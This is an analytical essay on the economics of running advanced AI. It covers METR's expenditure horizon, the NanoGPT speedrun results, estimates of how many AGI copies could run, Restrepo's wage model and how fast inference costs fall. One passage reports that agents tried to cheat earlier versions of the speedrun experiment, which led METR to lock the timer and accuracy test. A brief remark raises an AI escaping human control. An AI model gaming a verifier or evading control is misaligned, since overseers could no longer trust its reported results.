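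Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects each model's curve to start as a straight line parallel to the human one and then level off. It expects better models mainly to extend the straight part. Redwood's post illustrates this with invented data. Redwood guesses that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, and the critic's measurements support that guess. It also sees exceptions, such as the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably came in part from using much more computation relative to the human cost.

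In fields where answers are easy to check, Redwood Research expects a wide range in which extra computation still helps but with poor returns. In its example, each doubling of the horizon takes eight times as much computation, which multiplies the cost ratio by four. Starting from 3%, the ratio would reach 48% after two doublings and 192% after three, so an agent that began very cheap would be more expensive than a person once its horizon had grown eightfold.

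Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the cost of reaching any given capability level falls quickly, so such a high price might not last.

### Failed attempts and the cost of checking

A low cost per attempt is less useful when most attempts fail. *Agent economics* (2026) uses a rule that Ord proposed in 2025, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Under this rule, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. A later analysis by Gus Hamilton, which Ord considers probably right, suggests that the chance of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The success rate on a task of length t is then about 2^(−(t/h)^0.6), where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

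The table combines both rules with the 3% figure. It assumes that every attempt costs 3% of the human price for the task, that attempts succeed or fail independently, and that checking is free.

| Task length ÷ horizon | Success rate, constant risk | Cost ratio including failures | Success rate, falling risk | Cost ratio including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.06 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.12 | 35% | 0.09 |
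| 4 | 6% | 0.48 | 20% | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 7.7 | 9% | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 2,000 | 2.6% | 1.2 |

Under either rule, the agent is far cheaper than a person on tasks as long as its horizon and more expensive on tasks 16 times as long. Under a constant risk, a large price cut would add little to the length of task the agent can do more cheaply than a person. If computation became ten times cheaper, the agent would still cost about 200 times as much as a person on the longest tasks in the table.

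Checking an agent's work often costs more than the computation. Suppose an engineer charges $120 for a one-hour task and would need 15 minutes, or $30, to check an agent's attempt, which costs $3.60 in computation. If half the attempts succeed, a correct result takes two attempts and two checks on average. That costs $67.20, of which $60 pays for the engineer's time. If only a quarter succeed, the total rises to $134.40, which is more than the engineer charges to do the task alone. Even if computation were free, the checks would cost $120, so the agent would save nothing. With an automatic verifier, the same agent would need only $14.40 of computation per correct result.

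### Where the curves cross

Time horizons depend on whether a model passes or fails each task, but much work has no natural pass mark. For example, an engineer can always make a program a little faster. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring such work by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal improvement.

On a graph of improvement against dollars spent, the human line starts at zero and climbs steadily. The agent's curve also starts at zero and climbs much faster at first, but then it nearly flattens, so the human line eventually crosses it. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which they cross. The agent achieves more than a person would on any smaller budget, and less on any larger one.

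For example, suppose people achieve a 1% speedup for every $2,500, while an agent achieves 1% with its first $500 and nothing after that. The expenditure horizon is $2,500, but the agent saves only $2,000, because a sensible buyer would stop it after $500 and pay people for any further improvement.

METR uses a model of apple picking to explain why running the agent again wouldn't give another 1%. An agent can reach only the low apples, so few are left for it after the first run. People can reach higher ones. In this model, an agent's advantage shrinks as agents do more work on a problem, but doesn't shrink as people do more work on it.

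The measure doesn't work if an agent beats people at every budget, because the two lines never cross. In that case, a buyer can still compare the costs of reaching a fixed level of improvement. METR notes that the measure is also unstable when the lines have similar slopes.

### The NanoGPT experiment

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records, reducing the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

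To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours and improved speed by 9.8% in total. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record and adjusted its estimates upwards to match the interviews. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours per 1% speedup, which at $150 an hour is about $2,500. Individual records varied widely. One took 5 hours for a 1.3% speedup, or about $580 per 1%, and another took 16 hours for 0.3%, or $8,000 per 1%. The estimate excludes the contestants' computing costs, which were small, and the earlier research by others that the contestants used.

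METR then ran six AI models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each started from record 78, which had a training time of about 86 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own inference and on experiments with 32 chips. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR considers its set-up inefficient in how much it spends on experiments, but thinks that fixing this would not greatly change the horizons.

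GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of $0. Their apparent progress was random variation in training times, and it disappeared when METR reran their programs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and ended with a speedup of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 ended with about 1%. METR estimated that people would have charged $3,750 for a 1.5% speedup, so a run that spent its full $10,000 budget to reach it cost 2.7 times as much.

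The results depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The table also shows that returns diminished quickly. Opus 4.8 had found a speedup of 0.12% after spending $120 and 1.3% after spending $3,300, so each doubling of its spending added about a quarter of a percentage point. Even if that rate continued beyond $10,000, a 5% speedup would cost about $160 million, while people would charge about $12,500 for it.

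### Brittle tricks and cheating

Some of the speedups that METR confirmed were not usable in the contest. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to accept, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which he called the "coolest one", but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected several that depended on the exact target accuracy, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached that target.

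Agents had also tried to cheat in earlier versions of the experiment. METR then moved the timer and the accuracy test into files that the agents could not edit. The new version also checks that the model is untrained when the clock starts and calculates its accuracy independently, so an agent can't supply a pre-trained model or report a false score. These precautions add to the cost of using agents, because a cheap verifier is useful only if agents can't cheat it.

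When METR started the agents from a much older record, some of them recalled improvements that contestants had made later, so their results would have overstated how well they could find new ones. For the main experiment, METR chose a recent record and found no sign that the models recalled later records.

### Newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. We know of no later run that measures expenditure horizons for these models or their successors.

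However, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested many of them on a related contest, where the aim is to reach the target accuracy in fewer training steps. The starting program needs 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% of this gap, Opus 4.8 39.4%, Opus 5 53.6% and Fable 5 81.7%. Fable 5's best run lasted nearly nine days, much longer than the others, but within 24 hours it had done slightly better than Opus 4.8 did in three days.

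These scores are in steps rather than dollars, so they can't be converted into expenditure horizons. They suggest that METR's $3,300 is already too low for the best models, although none of the 18 models tested matched the human record.

Both experiments also measure agents working alone. People who use agents for the easy improvements and find the hard ones themselves might do better than people or agents alone, though METR has found that AI assistance can also make people less productive. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a heavily redacted METR study from November suggests that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This is compatible with a short expenditure horizon, since an agent that can't replace researchers may still save them a lot of time.

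### Why there is no single "cost of AGI"

On some tasks, more spending does not yet seem to help. In its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks like these, an agent can't replace a person, even if each attempt costs only a few cents.

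An AI's average cost across a whole job can be very misleading if the AI is much cheaper than a person at some tasks and much more expensive at others. Suppose an engineer's 40-hour week costs $4,800, and an AI can do 30 hours of that work at 3% of the human price and the other ten at ten times the human price. Using the AI for everything would cost $108 for the first 30 hours' work and $12,000 for the rest, about 2.5 times the engineer's pay. An employer who used the AI only for the cheaper 30 hours' work and paid the engineer for the remaining ten hours would spend $1,308, or 27% of the original cost.

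## How many copies of an early AGI could run at once?

Even an AGI that costs less than a person can do only as much work as the available chips allow. The number of copies that can run at once is:

copies = available compute ÷ inference compute per copy

The number of copies that could run at once is the available compute divided by the compute each copy needs, both measured in FLOP/s. Estimates for the first AGI range from about ten thousand copies to several billion, mainly because people disagree about how much compute each copy would need.

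### Running a model on the chips that trained it

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4. He reasoned that a company that has just trained a model still has the chips it used. He assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days (about 10 million seconds), so the chips could perform 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

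A model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to produce one token. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred it from Chinchilla scaling, the rule that a training budget is best used with about 20 tokens of data per parameter. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N² FLOP. For GPT-4, this gives N = 5 × 10¹¹ and an inference cost of 10¹² FLOP per token. The chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies if each needs 10 tokens a second to keep up with a person.

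Under the same rule, a model with ten times as many parameters takes 100 times as much compute to train. Its developer would have 100 times as much computing power, but each copy would need ten times as much to run, so the developer could run ten times as many copies. Davidson expected 3 million copies for the next generation and 30 million for the one after.

Fewer copies could run at once if the AGI were inefficient. The chips that trained GPT-4 could run 3,000 copies if each needed 100 times as much inference compute as Davidson assumed, and 30 copies if each needed 10,000 times as much.

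### What counts as one copy?

Ten tokens a second is a generous estimate of a person's speed, since people type about one token a second and read about five. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed 100 tokens a minute for a person's inner monologue, which would allow six times as many copies on the same chips.

But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR tasks that take people an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens for each second of human work. If GPT-4 had needed as many, Davidson's 3 million tokens a second would have done the work of only about 11,000 to 110,000 people.

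An early AGI might consist of many model instances working together. In an online discussion of these estimates, one reader expected the first transformative system to combine every available trick, perhaps including millions of such instances. In that case, chips that could run a million instances of the model would run only one AGI. We use "copy" to mean whatever amount of computation does one person's work at a person's speed.

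### From ten thousand copies to nine billion

In 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast that developers would reach AGI by 2027 and could then run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, which would soon work at ten times human speed. He assumed that the inference cost per token would stay flat as models grew, because the price of using OpenAI's models had not risen from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the chips that train a powerful AI to run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed, and says this matches the clusters projected for about 2027. Multiplying instances by speed gives the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of humans. He also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, but as an analogy, not a calculation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027, after large gains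 in algorithmic efficiency, a leading company will run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on just 6% of its compute. This is also equivalent to 50 million humans.

An online analysis from 2024 compared five methods for estimating the number of copies. The table applies them, along with Davidson's, to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the largest that Epoch AI then thought possible by 2030. Completing that run in 100 days requires 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. We assume 10 tokens a second per copy throughout. The last column uses the analysis's fifth method, which allows for an AI that needs more computation than it should to match one person, for instance because it keeps making and correcting mistakes.

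| Assumption about inference | Copies | Copies if each needs 1,000 times as much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per token grows as fast as training compute, from GPT-3's level | 10,000 | 10 |
| Each copy needs as much as a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 23 million | 23,000 |
| An H100 runs the model at 1/100 of its estimated speed for GPT-4 | 26 million | 26,000 |
| Model size follows Chinchilla scaling (Davidson) | 28 million | 28,000 |
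| Compute per token stays at GPT-4's level | 9 billion | 9 million |

The lowest estimate is the least plausible. It assumes that the ratio of training compute to inference compute would stay fixed, and the analysts who made the estimate found it hard to imagine why it would. The highest estimate starts from ChatGPT's estimated traffic in 2024, about 9 million tokens a second, and assumes that a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute would need no more compute per token to run.

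The three middle estimates agree closely, but partly by coincidence. A Chinchilla-optimal model of this size needs 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, which is close to the figure for the brain. The brain figure comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, and Cotra's human-lifetime anchor rests on a similar figure. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough "given the right software". An early AGI may not have the right software, so the brain is weak evidence of what its first copies would need.

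### The same calculation with 2026 figures

In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that the models of the time could do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It assumed that OpenAI used the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference and produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which would imply 80 million workers. GPT-5's token use on METR tasks implies 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined these two approaches to reach its estimate. Dividing the same compute by the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives only about 100,000 workers.

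Newer data raise the estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. At that ratio, it would have about 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for about 13 million digital workers if the estimate's other inputs are unchanged.

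We can also redo Davidson's calculation. Suppose an AGI took as much compute to train as Grok 4. By Chinchilla scaling it would have about 2 trillion parameters, so a copy producing 10 tokens a second would need 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. We assume that chips reach 10% of their rated speed during inference, within Epoch AI's range of 5% to 30%, and that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, slightly above Epoch AI's 2024 price in the low $2s. For the world total, we use 40 million H100-equivalents, the middle of our range for mid-2026.

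| Inference compute per copy | H100s per copy | Rent per copy per hour | Copies on all of OpenAI's chips | Copies on all the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.2 | $0.50 | 8.5 million | 190 million |
| 100 times as much | 21 | $52 | 85,000 | 1.9 million |
| 10,000 times as much | 2,100 | $5,200 | 850 | 19,000 |

Nobody knows which row of the table the first AGI will be in, and that uncertainty is much larger than the uncertainty about the hardware. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity ranges from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, a factor of less than two.

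### Reaching human level by thinking longer

Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the number of copies developers can run depends on how they reach human level. If they give each copy 100 times as much inference compute instead of improving the model through training, they can at first use it on only 1% as many tasks. Each tenfold increase in inference could also make the model up to ten times as expensive to use.

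Ord uses the rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. If AGI requires 100 times as much training compute as Grok 4 used, developers would need nearly three years to reach that level at fivefold growth a year. By Davidson's method, they could then run about 14 million copies on the training chips.

Developers could instead start from a model trained with only as much compute as Grok 4 and make up the difference with inference. By Ord's rule, each copy would then need about 720 times as much inference compute. The chips that trained the smaller model could run 1.4 million ordinary copies, but only about 2,000 with the extra inference. The developers would have AGI nearly three years earlier, but with about 7,000 times fewer copies. Each copy would cost about $370 an hour at the rent assumed above.

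If the first AGI costs more to run than human labour, its developer can't use profits from its work to rent more chips and run more copies. Ord thinks this could give researchers time to study the safety of such systems, and governments time to see demonstrations of them, before the systems transform society. A high running cost would also make a stolen model less useful, because the thief would have to pay for the inference.

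Ord's argument depends on developers using the extra inference compute on users' tasks. They could also use it during training, by having a slow, compute-intensive version of the model produce examples and then training a faster version on them. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version of AlphaZero, improved this way. This could let the capable model run on little compute, and Ord considers the possibility separately.

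Ord notes that many techniques for using extra inference compute stop improving results beyond some point, and Epoch AI finds that developers can typically trade training compute for inference compute only over a few orders of magnitude. A given model might therefore not reach AGI even with 10,000 times the usual inference compute.

The extra compute would also vary by task. A user might use 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard mathematical problem and nothing extra on a routine email. But a few hard tasks can use most of the compute. If 1% of tasks needed 10,000 times the normal amount and the rest needed the normal amount, the average would be about 100 times normal.

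We think Ord's scenario is plausible for the hardest work an early AGI can do, but less likely for ordinary work. On typical tasks within their horizons, current agents cost a few percent of a person's pay, so they might still be competitive at 20 times the cost.

### Outbidding everyone else for chips

Most of these estimates assume that a developer runs its AGI on the chips that trained it. A reader of the 2024 analysis objected that a profitable AGI would soon spread to most of the world's chips. A company whose AGI could do any remote job could turn rented compute directly into revenue. It could therefore pay more for cloud computing than any other customer, and use the profits to rent more. If two companies had AGI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run AGIs whichever company won. The reader added that AGIs could also spread if someone stole the model or it escaped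 human control.

The analysts replied that they expected long-term contracts to tie up some of the world's compute. They had already argued that an AGI company would face fierce competition for chips. A government might also keep an AGI off outside computers for security reasons. They expected only a few developers to be near the frontier, so they would multiply their estimates by two or three instead of using the whole world's compute. Another reader pointed out that customers would first have to choose to buy the AGI's work, and that a company able to outbid the whole world would already have transformed the economy.

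Competition may not stop an AI company from renting its rivals' chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay its direct competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most compute also belongs to companies that rent some of it out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that five American technology companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and all of them except Meta are major cloud providers.

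Still, taking over the compute market could take years. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would grow from 20% to 40% in two and a half years and to 80% in about five. An AGI might earn money faster than today's models, but its developer would still have to wait for some contracts to expire.

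The objection also depends on the AGI being cheap to run. Suppose a copy does work worth $30 an hour. If it needs about 0.2 H100s, its owner can pay up to $145 an hour for each chip, 58 times the assumed market price, and will outbid almost everyone. If it needs about 21 H100s, the owner can pay only $1.45 per chip, and existing customers will outbid it. A company with such an AGI would rent extra chips only for work worth more than $52 an hour. The number of chips per copy therefore determines whether the bidding objection or Ord's argument is right.

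### Workforces and research teams

A copy can work around the clock, so it can do as much as three people on eight-hour shifts. If each copy needed only the lowest amount of inference compute in our table, an AGI running on all of OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 25 million people, compared with 135 million full-time workers in the United States in 2024. If each copy needed 100 times as much compute, the AGI could do the work of about 250,000 people, or 0.2% of that workforce, which would hardly be noticeable in the economy as a whole.

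The effect might be very noticeable in AI research, because so few people work in it. Epoch AI puts the staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000, and not all of them are researchers. Even copies of the expensive AGI could outnumber them 25 to one if they ran on all of OpenAI's chips.

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company will devote 35% of its compute to experiments and only 6% to running its AI researchers. On 6% of OpenAI's chips, the AGI that needs 100 times as much compute for inference could do the work of about 15,000 people. One that needs 10,000 times as much could do the work of about 150.

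Research would not speed up in proportion to the number of workers, because experiments take time and the AGI might have only median ability in some necessary skills. An AGI far too expensive for most jobs could still accelerate AI research, and its developer would have a strong reason to use it there first.

### How compute could limit wages

If AGI can do every job, the cost of running it limits what employers will pay a person to do the same work. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) develops this into a model of the whole economy in which computing power grows without limit.

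In the model, either people or computers can do each kind of work, and α is the compute needed to match one person's output at that work. Before AGI, α is infinite for work that no computer can do. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for all valuable work. His definition includes physical work, so it is stronger than ours. It also allows for an AGI so expensive that nobody uses it for most jobs.

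Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or transporting goods, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and live entertainment, can stay at its present level without holding back growth. As compute grows, any bottleneck work that only people did would become valuable enough to automate, however high its α. Computers therefore eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

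In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + Σ αH)

Q is the economy's total compute, H is the number of workers with a given skill, and α is now the compute needed to replace one of them at the most compute-intensive work they can do. The sum is over all skills, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker adds as much to output as α units of compute would, so the wage is A × α. People whose supplementary work has not been automated earn less than A × α, because employers would automate the work if the wage were higher.

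Our table gives a rough idea of the limit. If replacing a worker takes 21 H100s at $2.50 an hour each, the limit is about $52 an hour, and someone who earns $30 would not be undercut. If it takes 0.2 H100s, the limit is 50 cents at the same rent. But companies would bid up the rent of chips that could do $30 worth of work for 50 cents, so wages would fall towards the limit only as far as new chips and better uses for them allowed.

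A high running cost also makes the transition gentler. When a shortage of compute delays automation, employers automate the tasks with the lowest α first, and workers gradually move to other tasks. In Restrepo's model, wages for particular skills fall at times, but total wages rise throughout. When compute is plentiful and only missing algorithms delay automation, employers automate each task as soon as someone discovers how. Workers' wages then drop suddenly when the last task that uses their skill becomes automatable.

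Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI, as long as labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If they earned less, some of them could do better by setting up a zone without AGI and producing as they used to. The proof fails if workers also need land or energy, since they would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Individual workers can lose in either case.

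Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because Q grows and the number of workers does not. Suppose replacing each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Replacing them all would take 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 44 times the combined rated speed of all AI chips in mid-2026. If that combined speed kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach this level in about four years, and labour's share of income could then be at most half. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much compute, reaching that point would take almost nine years.

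Once compute does all the bottleneck work, the economy grows at the same rate as compute. If AGI also does scientific research, that growth rate is multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β = 2 and compute growing at 10% a year, output would grow at 15% a year. Restrepo concludes that AGI need not cause explosive economic growth, since that would require explosive growth in compute.

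However, he takes the growth of compute as given, and an AGI might be able to speed it up. Epoch AI models an economy in which AIs make all the chips. With twice as many chips, it can run twice as many copies and train a better model, so that each copy gets more done with the same compute. If doubling training compute raises output as much as doubling inference compute, output quadruples. Chip production therefore grows faster and faster, at least until further training no longer makes the copies more efficient.

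Whether this happens depends on how much of chip production AIs can take over, including the factories and power stations. For now, people have to pay for the growth in compute out of an ordinary economy. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If the leading developers already used most of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute every year would mean more than doubling that spending each time. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

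## How long would a high running cost last?

Suppose an early AGI costs c times as much to run as a person would charge for the same work, and the cost of running an equally capable system falls by a factor of f each year. After t years the cost ratio is c / fᵗ. It reaches 1 when fᵗ = c, so the AI becomes as cheap as a person after

t = log c / log f

| Cost ratio at the start | Delay if f = 4 | Delay if f = 10 |
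|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 5 years | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10 years | 6 years |

Large differences in cost lead to fairly small differences in delay. Each tenfold increase in cost adds 1.7 years at f = 4 and one year at f = 10. The most expensive copy in our rent estimates costs $5,200 an hour. At f = 4, it would take 1.7 years to match the price of a consultant who charges $500 an hour, and 3.7 years to match that of a worker who earns $30 an hour.

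Matching the cost of human labor is not enough for widespread use, because employers also pay for failed attempts and for checking the work. Current agents cost about 3% of the human price on typical tasks. Falling from equal cost to that level would take another 2.5 years at f = 4, or 1.5 years at f = 10.

The formula does not suit a search through all programs. At f = 4, such a search could handle programs only two bits longer each year on the same budget.

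### How fast does a fixed ability get cheaper?

Genewein and colleagues use two trends to estimate f, the factor by which the cost of a fixed workload falls each year. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given inference workload about threefold a year. Together, these trends make a fixed workload at least four times cheaper each year. At a fourfold yearly fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

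The algorithmic figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived token prices, and estimated how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on practice versions of the AIME mathematics competition. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and 5.3 to 25.9 for AIME. On a software engineering benchmark, the data were too sparse to establish that the cost fell at all.

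Some of this fall came from companies accepting lower profits. To exclude that, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. The bill for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on one benchmark and 4.7-fold on the other. Chips of a given speed became 30% cheaper each year, which explains a factor of 1.43 and leaves a factor of about 3 for better algorithms. This figure excludes models that were poor value; across all open-weight models, the same calculation gives a factor of 0.85 on GPQA Diamond and 1.9 on the AIME.

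Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found a faster fall of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. His report for Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the report's most striking example. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with a model in OpenAI's o3 series cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold reduction. That is over 80-fold a year, much faster than even the overall trend in Roodman's data.

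Studies of the price per token find slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and calculated how the list price of a given capability changed. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to heavily used models and finds a fall of 71% a year.

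| What fell in price | Factor per year | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of a given speed | 1.4 to 1.5 | 17 to 19 |
| A token of given capability (Zhu) | 1.7 | 14 |
| The same, weighted by use (*Economic Depreciation*) | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| The computation for a fixed workload (Genewein and colleagues) | 4 | 5 |
| A fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 | 3 to 4.3 |
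| A fixed benchmark score (Roodman) | 13 | 2.7 |

An employer pays for finished work, so the last three rows are the most relevant to an AGI. A model that reaches the same answer with half as many tokens is cheaper even at the same price per token. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen, but the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier. Zhu acknowledges that these data cannot be used to test Roodman's result.

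Benchmark scores may also overstate how capable cheap models are. Developers often make these models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. We would therefore use an f between 4 and 10 for an early AGI and treat 13 as optimistic.

In the price studies, nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for the money. Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that two popular models became more expensive once people had adopted them. The first AGI might therefore stay expensive until its developer withdrew it, while a successor did the same work for less. If developers stopped training new models, for example because governments required a pause, most of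 the fall in cost might stop too.

### Why the best models keep getting more expensive

Any given ability gets cheaper over time, but the cost of running the best available model rises. Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost grew 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Only five to seven models per benchmark set a record in their data, which helps explain the wide range.

The cost of setting a new record can rise even as inference gets cheaper. If a unit of inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next record takes 100 times as many units, that record costs ten times as much as the last one. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, the best models improved only 12% to 14% faster than they would have at constant cost, perhaps because those fields gained more from better training.

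The formula applies to a fixed level of ability, so it predicts when the first AGI's work becomes cheap but not when the best AI's work does. The difference hardly matters for routine office work, because an employer who needs a competent accountant gains little from a brilliant one. It matters a great deal in contests. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. A defender can't save money by using an older model if the attackers have the latest one.

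The price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of achieving scores in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. If the first AGI followed the faster trend, a thousandfold cost gap would close in about two years.

### Does reinforcement learning leave a lasting burden?

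In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers use it to teach models to reason at length before they answer. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) argues that most of the benefit comes from the longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL training. At that rate, RL training would have to increase 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference. Later models fit the pattern. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1, but o1 could match it by using about three times as many tokens.

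RL still looked cheap because developers had started with so little of it. The first reasoning models cost perhaps 1% more to train than the models they came from. But most of their headline results required about 30 times as much inference, and a company can't spread that cost over more customers as it can with training. By July 2025, xAI was using about as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for the rest of its training. Increasing the RL compute another tenfold would multiply the total training compute by 5.5. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL compute, which is out of reach. Longer reasoning would then be the main remaining way to get better results from more compute.

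If developers reached AGI this way, a final step that took 100 times as much inference would add 3.3 years to the delay at f = 4, or two years at f = 10.

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that the cost of each use can be significant at first, but it doubted that the cost would stay high. Developers can distil a model's reasoning into a smaller model, and they can train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between two versions of Claude. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by a factor of three, which is equivalent to a factor of about five per year. In Epoch AI's example, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first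 manages it could cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

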